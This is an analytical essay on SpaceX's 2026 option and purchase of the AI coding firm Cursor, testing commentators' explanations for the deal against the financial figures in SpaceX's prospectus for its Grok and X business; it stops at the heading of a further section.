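# Enterprise coding revenue and the pre-IPO logic of SpaceX's Cursor deal

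## The companies, the deal and the question

On April 21, 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor is a San Francisco startup that makes AI software for programmers. If SpaceX decided against the purchase, it would pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). SpaceX was less than two months from its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, and had owned xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, for eleven weeks.

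Commentators soon argued from these facts that Grok was stuck in consumer chat, which cost a lot to run and brought in little, while its rival Anthropic had fast-growing revenue from coding tools sold to businesses. In their view, Cursor would give Grok a way into that market, and a deal in April would let SpaceX present the move to investors before they bought shares in June. SpaceX completed the purchase in August and has since published two quarters of accounts, so the April interpretation can now be compared with what followed.

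### Cursor and the tools it competes with

Cursor is both a coding assistant and the everyday name of its maker, whose legal name is Anysphere. The company was founded in 2022 (The Next Web, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*, 2026) and launched the assistant in 2023 (Business Today, *SpaceX buys Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026). Michael Truell, one of its four founders, runs it. Investors valued it at almost $30 billion at the end of 2025, and by the following April it was reportedly in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation (Nusca, *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor*, Fortune technology newsletter, 2026).

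The product is a code editor, the program in which a developer reads and writes software, with AI built in. Its simplest feature works like autocomplete on a phone. As the developer types, Cursor suggests the next few lines, and a keystroke accepts them. The developer can also describe a change in ordinary language, such as making a login page remember the user's email address. Cursor then proposes edits to every affected file, and the developer accepts or rejects them. More recently, developers have begun to hand whole tasks to coding agents, AI systems that read and change code, run tests and deliver the result with little supervision. Cursor describes its own history as a move from completing lines to "building AI teammates". More than a million people used the editor every day in April 2026, according to PitchBook (2026), a research firm that follows private companies.

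Cursor relied heavily on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write code, and all three sell competing coding tools. Part of what customers paid Cursor therefore went to its competitors, and the venture investor Tunguz (2026) argued that this dependence reduced Cursor's profits. The competitors could also stop supplying Cursor, and in August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the two companies had worked together for nearly four years.

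The two competing products that matter most here are Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex, OpenAI's. Claude Code first became popular in the terminal, the plain text window where programmers type commands, so developers could use it without adopting a new editor. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by the research firm Sacra, describes a wider shift from AI help inside the editor to agents that work from the terminal, and reports that Cursor responded by declaring a state of emergency and prioritizing training its own model. Fortune (2026) also lists Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules among the rival tools.

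Anthropic and OpenAI each had a strong model and a popular tool built on it. Cursor also had a popular tool, but too little computing power to train a leading model alone.

### Grok, xAI and SpaceX

xAI had the computers. Musk's AI company dates from 2023, and its main product is Grok, a family of large language models that people mostly meet as a chatbot, either in its own app or inside the social network X, formerly Twitter. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features in March 2026, out of some 550 million who used X or Grok at all, by the count in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

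Individuals can pay for Grok through SuperGrok subscriptions, which come in several tiers. SpaceX also lists Grok Business for small and medium teams, Grok Enterprise for larger organizations, a version for governments, and an interface through which developers can build Grok into their own software. Since Grok was never purely a consumer product, the commentators' argument has to be that its business products sold poorly. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* gives this some support, reporting that xAI had only limited adoption among businesses before the purchase.

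xAI became part of SpaceX in two steps. It bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX then bought xAI, with X inside it, effective February 2, 2026. The combined company had a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time, as Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Files Confidential IPO* (2026) reported. Musk controlled all three businesses, and for that reason SpaceX restated its past accounts as if they had belonged together all along. A 2025 figure for SpaceX's AI business thus describes a year in which SpaceX did not yet own it.

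In those accounts, the "AI segment" includes Grok, X and the company's AI computing, with Cursor added in August 2026. The computing consists mainly of Colossus, a group of data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceX uses to train Grok and also leases to other companies under what it calls cloud services agreements. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 under one such lease, as Fortune (2026) reported from the prospectus. Anthropic is also the rival whose coding revenue supposedly prompted the Cursor deal, and it was one of SpaceX's largest customers within weeks of that deal. xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

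### Some financial terms

Young software companies tend to report *annualized revenue*, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. A company that took in $200 million in March has annualized revenue of $2.4 billion, even if it took in only $1 billion over the previous twelve months. The figure will overstate the coming year's revenue if customers leave.

*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. For AI products that cost is mostly computing and fees to model providers. If a company charges $100 a month for a tool and spends $70 on these, its gross margin is 30 percent, and it still has to pay its engineers and salespeople from the remaining $30.

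A *revenue multiple* is a company's price divided by its yearly or annualized revenue. PitchBook put Cursor's annualized revenue at $2 billion in April, so a price of $60 billion was 30 times revenue. In June The Next Web cited about $2.6 billion in annualized revenue from businesses alone, which would make the multiple about 23.

A *call option* is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price within a set period. With an option to buy Cursor at $60 billion, SpaceX would gain $20 billion by buying if Cursor were worth $80 billion, and could decline if it were worth $40 billion. Declining would not have been free, because of the $10 billion payment.

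A *prospectus* sets out a company's business, accounts and risks for people who may buy its shares. In the United States it forms the main part of Form S-1, which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. A company can submit confidential drafts before it publishes one. Early versions omit some details. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, leaves the number of shares and their price blank. The company announced both on June 11 in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), offering 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in all.

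### The order of events

Two of the dates need settling, because published accounts differ or invite confusion.

The cover of SpaceX's first confidential draft IPO filing, now public, is dated March 30 (*Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Many outlets, including Axios in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), date the filing to April 1. That is the day Bloomberg Law broke the news in *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A revised draft, SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on May 7.

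SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on August 14, according to a SpaceX regulatory filing cited by Verdict (2026). Cursor (2026) announced the closing on X the same day. The Next Web reported that Cursor had announced a separate deal on August 13, its own purchase of a smaller company called Firetiger.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Investors value Cursor at almost $30 billion | Nusca |
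| February 2, 2026 | SpaceX's purchase of xAI takes effect | SpaceX |
| March 30 | SpaceX submits its first confidential draft for an IPO | SpaceX |
| April 21 | SpaceX announces its right to buy Cursor for $60 billion | PitchBook |
| May 7 | SpaceX submits its second confidential draft | SpaceX |
| May 20 | SpaceX files its prospectus publicly | SpaceX |
| June 12 | SpaceX's shares begin trading, after a sale at $135 each | SpaceX |
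| June 16 | SpaceX discloses a binding agreement to buy Cursor | The Next Web |
| August 14 | The purchase closes | Verdict |

SpaceX announced the Cursor option 22 days after sending the SEC a first draft of its prospectus and 16 days before sending the next. It had therefore committed to the IPO process before the deal became public, but still had time to include the deal in the prospectus. It signed the binding agreement only after its shares had begun trading.

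### Three claims in one

The commentators' reading bundles together claims that need different evidence, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

Grok's consumer business may have been costly and earned little. SpaceX reported an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion for its AI segment in 2025. But that segment also includes X, which sells advertising, and the data centers. The loss might come mostly from building computing capacity for future models, in which case it would be weak evidence about whether chat subscriptions cover their costs.

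Another is that business coding was lucrative and Cursor gave SpaceX access to it. This holds only if companies are spending heavily on AI for coding under their own contracts (enterprise revenue, as opposed to subscriptions that individuals buy) and if owning Cursor brings SpaceX those customers in a way that helps Grok. The second condition may not hold, because a company that chose Cursor for its range of models from several makers may not want Grok. WTOP (2026) assumed that it would hold when it described Cursor's reach among software engineers as access to a new customer base.

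In a rival account of the deal, Cursor's sales were secondary to its data. Sacra stresses Cursor's record of developers' edits and accepted suggestions, which xAI needed to train a model that codes well. The two motives are compatible, and a better coding model would presumably sell better too. But the sign of success to watch is revenue from businesses if SpaceX wanted Cursor's customers, and how well Grok writes code if it wanted the data.

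The last claim is that SpaceX chose the timing with the IPO in mind. SpaceX was three weeks into its IPO filing, so it was almost certainly aware of how the two would coincide. The stronger claim is that it would have acted later or differently without a listing ahead, but Cursor's own fundraising is a serious alternative explanation. Cursor was on track to close a $2 billion funding round at a valuation of $50 billion before SpaceX stepped in, according to The Next Web. A buyer who waited for that round to close would probably have faced a higher price and a new set of investors to satisfy. SpaceX would therefore have had a reason to act in April whether or not it planned to sell shares in June. The companies had also been drawing closer for some time. *SpaceX Holds Option to Buy AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion* (Babu, 2026), published by Reuters, reports that two of Cursor's product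 engineering heads had announced in March that they were joining SpaceX.

### Why the motive has to be inferred

SpaceX gave its own reason for the deal in an announcement of 72 words, by PitchBook's count. It said that Cursor's "leading product and distribution to expert software engineers", together with the Colossus computers, would let it build the world's most useful models. In the passage that Babu quotes, SpaceX mentions neither revenue nor the IPO.

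The omission is weak evidence, because SpaceX would have had no reason to mention raising its share price whether or not that was part of its motive. The stated reason also fits every account above, since "distribution" could mean customers to sell to or users to learn from. Musk came closer to stating a commercial motive in August, when, according to Business Today, he told staff that the company "must succeed on the software front". By then the deal was four months old and the shares were already trading, so the remark is better evidence of what SpaceX wanted from Cursor that summer than of why it acted in April.

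The remaining evidence is indirect: how much Grok was earning and costing when SpaceX made the offer, how much businesses were paying for coding tools and to whom, what the contract allowed, and what SpaceX chose to tell investors. Later results are weaker evidence. They can show whether the purchase brought in business revenue, but a deal can succeed for reasons the buyer never had in mind, or fail even if commentators were right about why the buyer made it.

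## What commentators said in April 2026

The first explanations of the deal appeared within hours of SpaceX's announcement, and most of those discussed here followed within three days. Commentators worked from two short posts on X, a Cursor blog post, press reports about Cursor's fundraising and staff, and their own knowledge of the AI coding market. The companies had not released the option contract, and SpaceX did not publish its prospectus until May 20, so commentators could not check Grok's revenue or costs against audited accounts. Where several of them agree, they were mostly reasoning from the same few facts. Their articles are good evidence of how the deal looked to people who followed the industry, but much weaker evidence of why Musk wanted it.

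### What the companies said

SpaceX announced in a post that it was working with Cursor on "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI", where knowledge work presumably means office tasks other than programming. Dotan (2026), in *xAI's Move to Buy Cursor Shows the Promise & the Risks*, called the post carefully worded and reported that Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, had told his staff about the partnership shortly before. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026), a New York Times story came out just after the post and cited two people who said that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $50 billion. The Times then revised the story to describe an option. So a leak may explain why SpaceX made the announcement that day, whatever its reasons for making the deal that month.

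Cursor, like SpaceX, described a project to build better models. Truell replied on X that he was "excited to partner with the SpaceX team to scale up Composer", according to Neowin's *Elon Musk's SpaceX aims for AI dominance* (2026). Composer is the coding model that Cursor trains in-house. Cursor wrote in its blog post that a shortage of computing power had held back Composer's training, according to The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* (2026).

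Musk had been more candid in March, when, according to Martin Peers of The Information, he said that xAI was not "built right first time around" and needed a complete rebuild. The AI Corner's *SpaceX just offered $60 billion for Cursor* (2026) reports that xAI also publicly admitted Grok "is currently behind in coding". These remarks deserve more weight than the announcement, because a company preparing to sell shares has no obvious reason to criticize its own product. They establish that xAI knew about its weakness, but not whether Musk already had Cursor in mind as the remedy.

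The connection between a purchase of Cursor and the hiring that month of two of its engineering leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Both reported directly to Musk at xAI, according to TechCrunch's *SpaceX is working with Cursor* (2026), and The AI Corner concluded that the April deal had been "visible from miles away". But when they were hired, the two engineers said they would work on SpaceX's lunar projects as well as on xAI, and Babu quotes Musk's welcome, which was about "orbital space centers" and launching cargo from the Moon. A better sign of the deal was the report, a week before the announcement, that xAI would rent Cursor tens of thousands of chips to train its next model. TechCrunch and The Next Web both mention this report.

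### Business revenue for Grok

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson came closest to arguing that Musk was giving up on growth for its own sake and going after customers who pay. In *Musk Chases the Smart AI Money in $60 Billion Deal*, published on April 24, Olson (2026) wrote that "blitzscaling", the investor Reid Hoffman's word for dominating a market by growing extremely fast, made fortunes in social media, ride-hailing and streaming but has done much less for AI companies. She thought Musk's expensive partnership with Cursor showed how futile the strategy can be.

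The likely reason for the difference is the cost of each extra user. A social network spends almost nothing to show its pages to one more person. A chatbot needs computing for every answer, so a company that gives answers away to win users can lose more money as it grows more popular. An employer that pays for its programmers' tools can cover that cost, and may pay a good deal more if the tools save the programmers enough time. Olson could not yet tell whether Grok was losing money this way, because its accounts would not be public for another month.

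Other reports supplied the second half of the argument, that coding was where AI companies could make money. Babu, for Reuters, called AI tools for developers a "lucrative" market in which AI companies had found early commercial success, and wrote that the deal could give xAI a stronger foothold there. The Next Web reported that more than half of the Fortune 500 used Cursor. It also reported that OpenAI's Codex had three million weekly users and that Claude Code had become the tool professional engineers used most, while xAI had nothing comparable. It argued that buying Cursor's distribution would get SpaceX into the market faster than building its own product.

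All of this concerns Cursor's revenue, not Grok's. TechCrunch pointed out that Cursor was still selling access to Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in April, so choosing Cursor did not mean choosing Grok. The Fortune 500 figure also covers any amount of use, so it may include companies where one team had tried the tool. The commentators had a reasonable case that SpaceX was buying a business with paying corporate customers, but much less support for the idea that those customers would adopt Grok.

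### A story for the listing

TechCrunch wrote that the partnership "can only be seen in the context of" the coming IPO. It reasoned that investors who wanted more from SpaceX than rockets and satellites might see Cursor as another source of value in Musk's growing collection of companies. The Next Web said an option to buy Cursor would add "narrative and commercial value" to the prospectus even if SpaceX never used it, since the company could tell investors about a fast-growing software business before paying for it.

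Everest Group's *SpaceX-Cursor deal amid the vertical integration wars* (2026), an undated analysis from before the listing, agreed that the timing was "unlikely to be coincidental". The research firm expected that if SpaceX exercised the option, Cursor would be the software business that justified a record valuation by the time of the IPO. SpaceX instead signed the binding agreement four days after trading began, so IPO investors bought shares in a company that had a right to Cursor's revenue but did not yet have the revenue itself. This is still consistent with The Next Web's account, in which the option was enough.

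The Associated Press's *SpaceX says it can buy AI coding tool Cursor for $60B* (2026) and Babu mentioned the deal and the IPO together without claiming that one explained the other. The AP article described SpaceX as looking for ways to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI "ahead of a planned Wall Street debut". That wording gives only the order of events, though readers could easily take it as support for the IPO explanation.

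Peers thought the deal would hurt SpaceX's appeal to IPO investors. He wrote that Musk's pitch to them had become "a bit more complicated" because SpaceX had paid $250 billion in stock for xAI in February and now seemed to need a second company to do what xAI was supposed to do. That raised the question of what shareholders had received for the first purchase. Since experienced reporters disagreed about whether the announcement would make the shares more attractive, its closeness to the IPO is weak evidence that SpaceX made it for that purpose. Musk may, however, have been more confident than Peers about how investors would react.

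### Catching up in coding

The most common explanation was that SpaceX wanted to catch up in AI coding. Bloomberg Law described the deal as part of SpaceX's efforts to "catch up with rivals in AI coding tools". The Decoder wrote that it filled a gap that xAI, which was also losing staff, had not managed to close alone. Peers wrote that the main reason Musk would consider buying Cursor was that his own startup could not catch the leaders. Tech Brew's *Deal or no deal* (2026) suggested that the decision to buy might depend on whether Cursor could help xAI catch up. This explanation requires the fewest assumptions, because xAI had admitted the problem and the two companies had announced a joint effort to build coding models.

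Cursor's potential contribution is less obvious, because it had no leading model to sell. TechCrunch judged that neither company's own models could match the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, and The Decoder reported that Cursor's in-house model had turned out to be a modified version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. But Cursor did have engineers who knew how to build a popular coding tool, and a very large record of programmers using it. Every time a developer accepts, rewrites or discards a suggested change, Cursor can learn something about what good code looks like in a real project. A model trained on those records should make better suggestions, which attract more developers, who generate more records.

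The best evidence that SpaceX wanted the records dates from after April. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it expected Cursor's data to improve "model training and inference, including with respect to Grok", Fortune (2026) reported in June. In August, Musk told Cursor's staff that Grok was not the leader in its market and desperately needed to catch up, according to Gizmodo's summary of a report by The Information. Both statements fit what xAI had conceded in March, so SpaceX's account on this point was at least consistent over several months.

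SpaceX could want both a better model and more revenue. But it could have tolerated a year of flat sales while a new model was in training only if it mainly wanted Cursor's data and engineers rather than its customers.

### A use for Colossus

Everest Group's deeper explanation for the deal was that SpaceX needed to earn money from its computers; it called the IPO the "surface answer". It divided AI coding into three layers: the computing, the model, and the tool that developers use. Google had all three, with its own chips, its Gemini models and a coding assistant built on them. OpenAI had GPT and Codex, with computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Anthropic had Claude and Claude Code, with computing from Amazon. SpaceX had Colossus for computing and Grok as its model, but no tool that many developers wanted. Everest Group argued that without one, Colossus was "infrastructure without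 a business model". The Next Web similarly wrote that SpaceX had no leading application to route its computing through.

Cursor was in the opposite position, which may explain the April date better than anything on SpaceX's side. The Decoder reported that Claude Code had been taking more and more of Cursor's customers. The AI Corner recalled that when OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, another AI code editor, Anthropic immediately cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. A partnership with SpaceX gave Cursor the computing power to train Composer on a much larger scale, some protection if a supplier cut it off, and at least $10 billion even if SpaceX decided not to buy it.

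None of these writers gave a figure for how much of Colossus was idle, so their argument is hard to assess. The need to fill the data centers was also a good reason to partner with Cursor but a rather poor one to buy it. xAI was already going to rent chips to Cursor before the deal, and an ordinary rental contract would have used the idle capacity without a $60 billion purchase. Within weeks SpaceX had leased computing to Anthropic on a far larger scale, so it could evidently make money from Colossus without owning a coding tool.

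### Keeping Cursor from rivals

Nusca saw "an air of inevitability" in SpaceX taking Cursor "off the table". He quoted his Fortune colleague Allie Garfinkle, who had written in March that some investors expected OpenAI to acquire Cursor in a very large deal. Nusca joked that Musk would surely never let that happen. OpenAI had reportedly looked into buying Cursor early in 2025, and The Next Web reported that Cursor had turned it down. Microsoft had also considered buying Cursor but decided against it, according to a CNBC report cited by Moneywise.

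So the two potential buyers named in these reports had either failed or lost interest, and no one reported a competing bid in April. Cursor's more pressing alternative was a funding round that the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital and the chipmaker Nvidia were expected to join. The Decoder wrote that Cursor had halted the round as part of the deal, while The Next Web thought it unclear whether the round would go ahead. If The Decoder was right, the option kept Cursor from investors who would have left it independent, rather than from a rival buyer. Even so, an independent Cursor would have been freer to choose a different partner later.

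### Granda's dissent

Franco Granda, who covers large private companies for PitchBook, published the most detailed criticism, *SpaceX x Cursor* (Granda, 2026), two days after the announcement. He did not dispute that Cursor was a good business, and he described the price as "rich but not irrational" for a tool with real momentum among companies. He objected to what the deal revealed about xAI and to how much SpaceX would have to keep spending on it.

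Granda saw the deal as an admission that xAI's models were not competitive, because otherwise SpaceX would not need to pay an outside team between $10 billion and $60 billion to train coding models on SpaceX's own computers. xAI was supposed to have two advantages over other laboratories, live data from X and enormous computing power, but neither had produced a model that could compete with the best. Several of its founders had left, and Granda thought the reorganization that followed had probably disrupted the company at a bad time. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing new features at a record pace, and he wrote that "the gap is not narrowing".

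Granda pointed to the $13 billion that xAI had spent on chips and data centers in 2025, the roughly $17.5 billion used to pay down its debts early, and the commitment to Cursor. Adding these together would overstate the total, since xAI presumably borrowed some of the money to buy the chips. He estimated that xAI was losing 44 cents for every dollar of revenue, even before interest, taxes and the declining value of its equipment. Citing The Information, he noted that xAI expected to stay unprofitable until at least 2029. He argued that investors in the IPO should ask how much more it would cost to make xAI competitive, and whether SpaceX would do better to spend that money on its Starship rocket and its Starlink satellite internet service, which already had momentum.

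Granda valued SpaceX's rocket and satellite operations at about $1.5 trillion, against a rumored IPO valuation of $2 trillion. In his view, the remaining $500 billion, a quarter of the price, was a premium for a good story that rested mainly on xAI. Cursor made that story more exciting but the company harder to value, which is what he meant when he called the deal "significant noise" for the IPO. Granda and TechCrunch could both be right about the listing, because Cursor might attract investors who wanted a larger AI business and deter those who wanted a company that was easier to value.

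By his account, SpaceX would buy Cursor if Cursor used Colossus to train a coding model that could rival Codex and Claude Code. If the training failed, SpaceX would pay the $10 billion and keep whatever it had learned, having avoided spending another $50 billion on something that did not improve its technology. He saw Cursor as the clear winner, since its investors and employees stood to get double the valuation of five months earlier. Semafor was more sardonic about the terms, writing that Cursor would sell itself "maybe, sometime, if Elon Musk feels like it". Like Granda, it compared the $10 billion to the largest breakup fee on record.

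In April he had expected the whole purchase to depend on Composer. By June he was telling Fortune that SpaceX also had a defensive motive, and that paying with highly valued stock was an easy way to make sure no rival owned Cursor, "almost regardless" of whether Composer ever became a leading model. The later view is more plausible for a buyer whose shares had just started trading at a high price, but the change also shows how quickly events could alter a well-informed analyst's explanation of the deal.

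Granda's most useful warning was that a SpaceX purchase could drive away the developers who made Cursor worth buying. They liked being able to choose whichever model worked best, and SpaceX would presumably push them toward Grok. The issue was still relevant in December, when SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build and Ehsan (2026) observed in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers had picked Cursor partly because it felt neutral.

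### What each explanation implies

The explanations lead to different expectations about what SpaceX would report and release after April.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Business revenue for Grok | Cursor's corporate customers start paying for Grok, and business revenue grows by more than Cursor brought with it | Business revenue rises only by what Cursor was already earning |
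| A story for the listing | SpaceX gives Cursor a prominent place in its prospectus and ties it to future growth | SpaceX says little about Cursor to investors before June |
| Catching up in coding | New models trained with Cursor's data come close to Claude and GPT at writing code | Cursor's users keep choosing rival models when they can |
| A use for Colossus | Cursor takes up a large share of the computing | SpaceX leases most of its spare capacity to other companies |
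| Keeping Cursor from rivals | SpaceX buys Cursor even if the joint model disappoints | SpaceX lets the option lapse and leaves Cursor free to sell to a competitor |
| Granda's dissent | Spending and losses on AI keep growing, and Cursor loses users as it becomes less neutral | Losses shrink while Cursor keeps its users |

A rise in SpaceX's revenue after it bought Cursor could easily be misread, because SpaceX would add Cursor's sales to its own accounts whether or not the purchase had achieved anything. Cursor had reached $2.6 billion in annualized business revenue by June. At that rate, it would bring in about $340 million in the 48 days between the closing and the end of September, even with no further growth. Only revenue above that amount would suggest that the combined company was selling something the two could not sell separately.

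Granda also predicted in his note that the deal's "opaque timing" would benefit SpaceX by letting it leave details about Cursor out of the prospectus. This conflicts with the IPO explanation, because a company that had arranged the deal to impress investors would want those details included.

Grok's and Cursor's sales could also move in opposite directions. If SpaceX made Grok the default and restricted the alternatives, more businesses would use Grok at first, which would seem to support the revenue explanation. But customers who came for Claude or GPT might leave when their contracts ran out, and those on yearly contracts might not leave until well after the first results. Early growth in Grok's use would be more convincing if customers chose Grok while Cursor still offered the rival models.

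## What SpaceX's prospectus says about Grok's revenue and costs

SpaceX's May 20 prospectus let commentators check their guesses about what Grok earned for the first time. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* called it the first audited public look at how Starlink and the xAI merger had reshaped the company. SpaceX filed an amended version on June 1, with audited accounts for 2023 to 2025 and unaudited accounts for the first three months of 2026.

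The prospectus is also a sales pitch. It describes Grok as "one of the world's most advanced frontier models", two months after Musk had said that xAI needed a complete rebuild. Investors can sue over false statements of important facts in a prospectus, so SpaceX took a greater legal risk with these claims than with a post on X. But a claim that begins "we believe" is much harder to prove false than a revenue figure, and the cover page warns that the SEC has not vouched for the document's accuracy. The counts of users and subscribers are moderately trustworthy, because they are specific enough to be proved false but come from SpaceX's own records and not from the audited accounts.

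### The AI segment's accounts

The AI segment brought in $3.2 billion in 2025, about 17 percent of SpaceX's revenue, and had costs of $9.6 billion. Tunguz put its operating margin at minus 199 percent, or a loss of about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses together made an operating profit of $3.8 billion that year, but the AI segment's $6.4 billion loss left the whole company with an operating loss of $2.6 billion. After interest, taxes and other items, the company lost $4.9 billion, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

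SpaceX reported these figures for the segment, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,620 | 3,201 | 727 | 818 |
| Cost of revenue | 1,687 | 2,178 | 451 | 456 |
| Research and development | 1,176 | 5,064 | 908 | 2,379 |
| Selling, general and administrative | 1,105 | 1,827 | 300 | 463 |
| Restructuring | 213 | 487 | 4 | −11 |
| Operating loss | 1,561 | 6,355 | 936 | 2,469 |
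| Capital spending | 5,633 | 12,727 | 2,567 | 7,723 |

The business's finances were worsening when SpaceX made its offer for Cursor. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue was 12.5 percent higher than a year earlier, but the loss was 164 percent larger. These figures include no rent from Anthropic because that lease dates from May.

Granda's April estimate of a 44-cent loss on each dollar of revenue was close. The nearest equivalent from SpaceX's figures is a loss of 39 cents for 2025, though this leaves out restructuring costs and share-based pay as well as the items Granda excluded. The loss rose to 74 cents in the first quarter of 2026.

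The capital spending should not be added to the loss, because the two count the same purchases at different times. SpaceX counts a chip's full price as capital spending when it buys the chip, but spreads the expense over the years it expects to use the chip. This yearly expense is called depreciation. Most of the $12.7 billion that SpaceX spent in 2025 will therefore reduce profits in later years. Depreciation and similar charges in the AI segment were already $1.5 billion in the quarter that ended in March, almost twice what the segment earned from customers.

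### Where the revenue came from

SpaceX divides the segment's revenue into advertising on X and a group it calls "AI solutions and infrastructure". The second group includes subscriptions to X and Grok, licenses that let other companies use X's data, and fees from developers who build Grok into their own software. In its discussion of results, SpaceX explains how much each source grew or shrank, and subtracting the named sources from the total leaves a small remainder. The changes from a year earlier, in millions of dollars, were:

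| | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −595 | +116 | −100 |
| Subscriptions | +157 | +365 | +177 |
| Data licensing | +90 | +88 | +12 |
| Everything else | +7 | +12 | +2 |
| All revenue | −341 | +581 | +91 |

These changes allow a rough estimate of Grok's revenue. SpaceX states that "substantially all" of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X, so Grok had almost no sales of its own before 2025. If Grok accounted for the entire rise in subscriptions in 2025 and all of the remainder, its own revenue that year was roughly $380 million, or 12 percent of the segment's total. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the new subscription money presumably went to X. It could be higher only if X's own subscriptions shrank. X's paid plans also include access to Grok, though, and some people may buy them mainly for that.

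The remainder matters most to the commentators' argument because it should include the fees developers pay to use Grok in their software. It grew by about $2 million in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX also sells Grok Business and Grok Enterprise as subscriptions, and may count that revenue under subscriptions instead. But even if companies had provided half of the quarter's growth in subscriptions, they would have added only about $350 million a year, compared with Cursor's annualized revenue of around $2 billion at the time.

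Other businesses paid the AI segment mostly for advertising space and X's data, neither of which required them to use Grok. The segment grew slowly in the first quarter because advertising fell. SpaceX attributes the decline to a rebuild of X's advertising system that briefly disrupted sales.

SpaceX names United Airlines, Carnival, Maersk and John Deere as Starlink customers, and reports that no Starlink business customer worth more than $750,000 a year has chosen to leave since 2023. In the matching passage on Grok's products for companies and governments, it names no customers and gives no sales figures, saying only that it believes these products "will be attractive to enterprises and governments". Some customers, especially government agencies, may have wanted privacy. But a company about to sell shares has every reason to mention well-known customers, so the omission is further evidence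 that The Next Web was probably right that few businesses had adopted Grok.

Consumers were a better source of growth. The number of people paying for a SuperGrok plan rose from about 0.9 million at the end of December to 1.9 million at the end of March. The March count includes SuperGrok Lite, a basic plan missing from the December count, so revenue may have grown more slowly than the number of subscribers. Subscribers were also still a small group compared with the 117 million people who used Grok's features each month. At an illustrative average of $20 a month, the 1.9 million subscribers would bring in about $460 million a year. Grok's consumer business seems to have earned little, but it was growing faster than anything else in the segment.

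### What was costly about Grok

"Costly consumer chat" can describe two different problems. A chatbot may cost so much to run that each new user adds to the losses, as Olson described in April. Or it may be cheap to run but very expensive to develop, in which case more paying users help, because the cost of training the model stays the same however many people use it. The data centers complicate both cases, because SpaceX can use the same chips to answer questions or train the next model, or it can rent them out.

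In principle, the accounts separate running costs from development costs fairly well. Cost of revenue includes the servers, energy and cloud hosting that keep X and Grok available, along with payment fees and the money X pays to people who post popular content. Research and development includes the staff and computing used to train Grok. The cost of answering people who use Grok for free presumably belongs in cost of revenue, though the category descriptions don't mention them specifically. The split also depends on how SpaceX divides its computers between running its services and developing them. Neither category separates Grok from X, or consumers from businesses.

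The segment spent far more on development than on serving its users. Research and development cost $5.1 billion in 2025, equal to 80 percent of the operating loss. That was $3.9 billion more than the year before, with $1.7 billion of the increase coming from depreciation of chips, $1.4 billion from data centers and rented computing, and $0.8 billion from staff and overhead. Cost of revenue was $2.2 billion, which gave the segment a gross margin of 32 percent. The segment as a whole therefore earned more from its users and advertisers than it spent on serving them, though advertising on X may have been paying for Grok's answers.

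Even without its research and restructuring costs, the segment would have lost about $800 million in 2025 because it spent $1.8 billion on sales, administration, legal and similar expenses. In the first quarter of 2026, the loss on the same basis was about $100 million. The restructuring charge was unrelated to Grok and came mainly from settlements with people who lost their jobs at Twitter after Musk bought it in 2022.

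There is one piece of evidence that chat itself was expensive to run. SpaceX attributes $412 million of extra infrastructure and cloud costs in 2025 to "increased subscriber revenue", while subscription revenue rose by only $365 million. Taken literally, each new dollar from subscribers required $1.13 of additional computing. Adding subscription revenue would then lose money, which would strongly support the commentators.

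The next quarter does not fit this pattern. Subscription revenue was $177 million higher than a year earlier, but cost of revenue rose by only $5 million. Payments to X's content creators and to payment processors rose by $89 million, but charges for older technology fell by the same amount, so the remaining costs, which include the servers used to answer users, grew by about $5 million. SpaceX may have paid in 2025 for capacity it didn't fill until 2026, found cheaper ways to run Grok, or assigned more of its chips to research, where depreciation rose by $908 million. The accounts don't show which of these happened, so the evidence that Grok lost money on each answer comes from a single year and SpaceX's own explanation of it.

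The consumer label is also misleading for the largest cost, training, because SpaceX would need a better Grok to sell to businesses too. A model that writes code well may need even more training. SpaceX warned investors that its agreement to provide Cursor with computing could increase research spending. Revenue from business coding could help pay for Grok's development, but SpaceX did not present the move as a way to spend less.

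### The $22.7 trillion market

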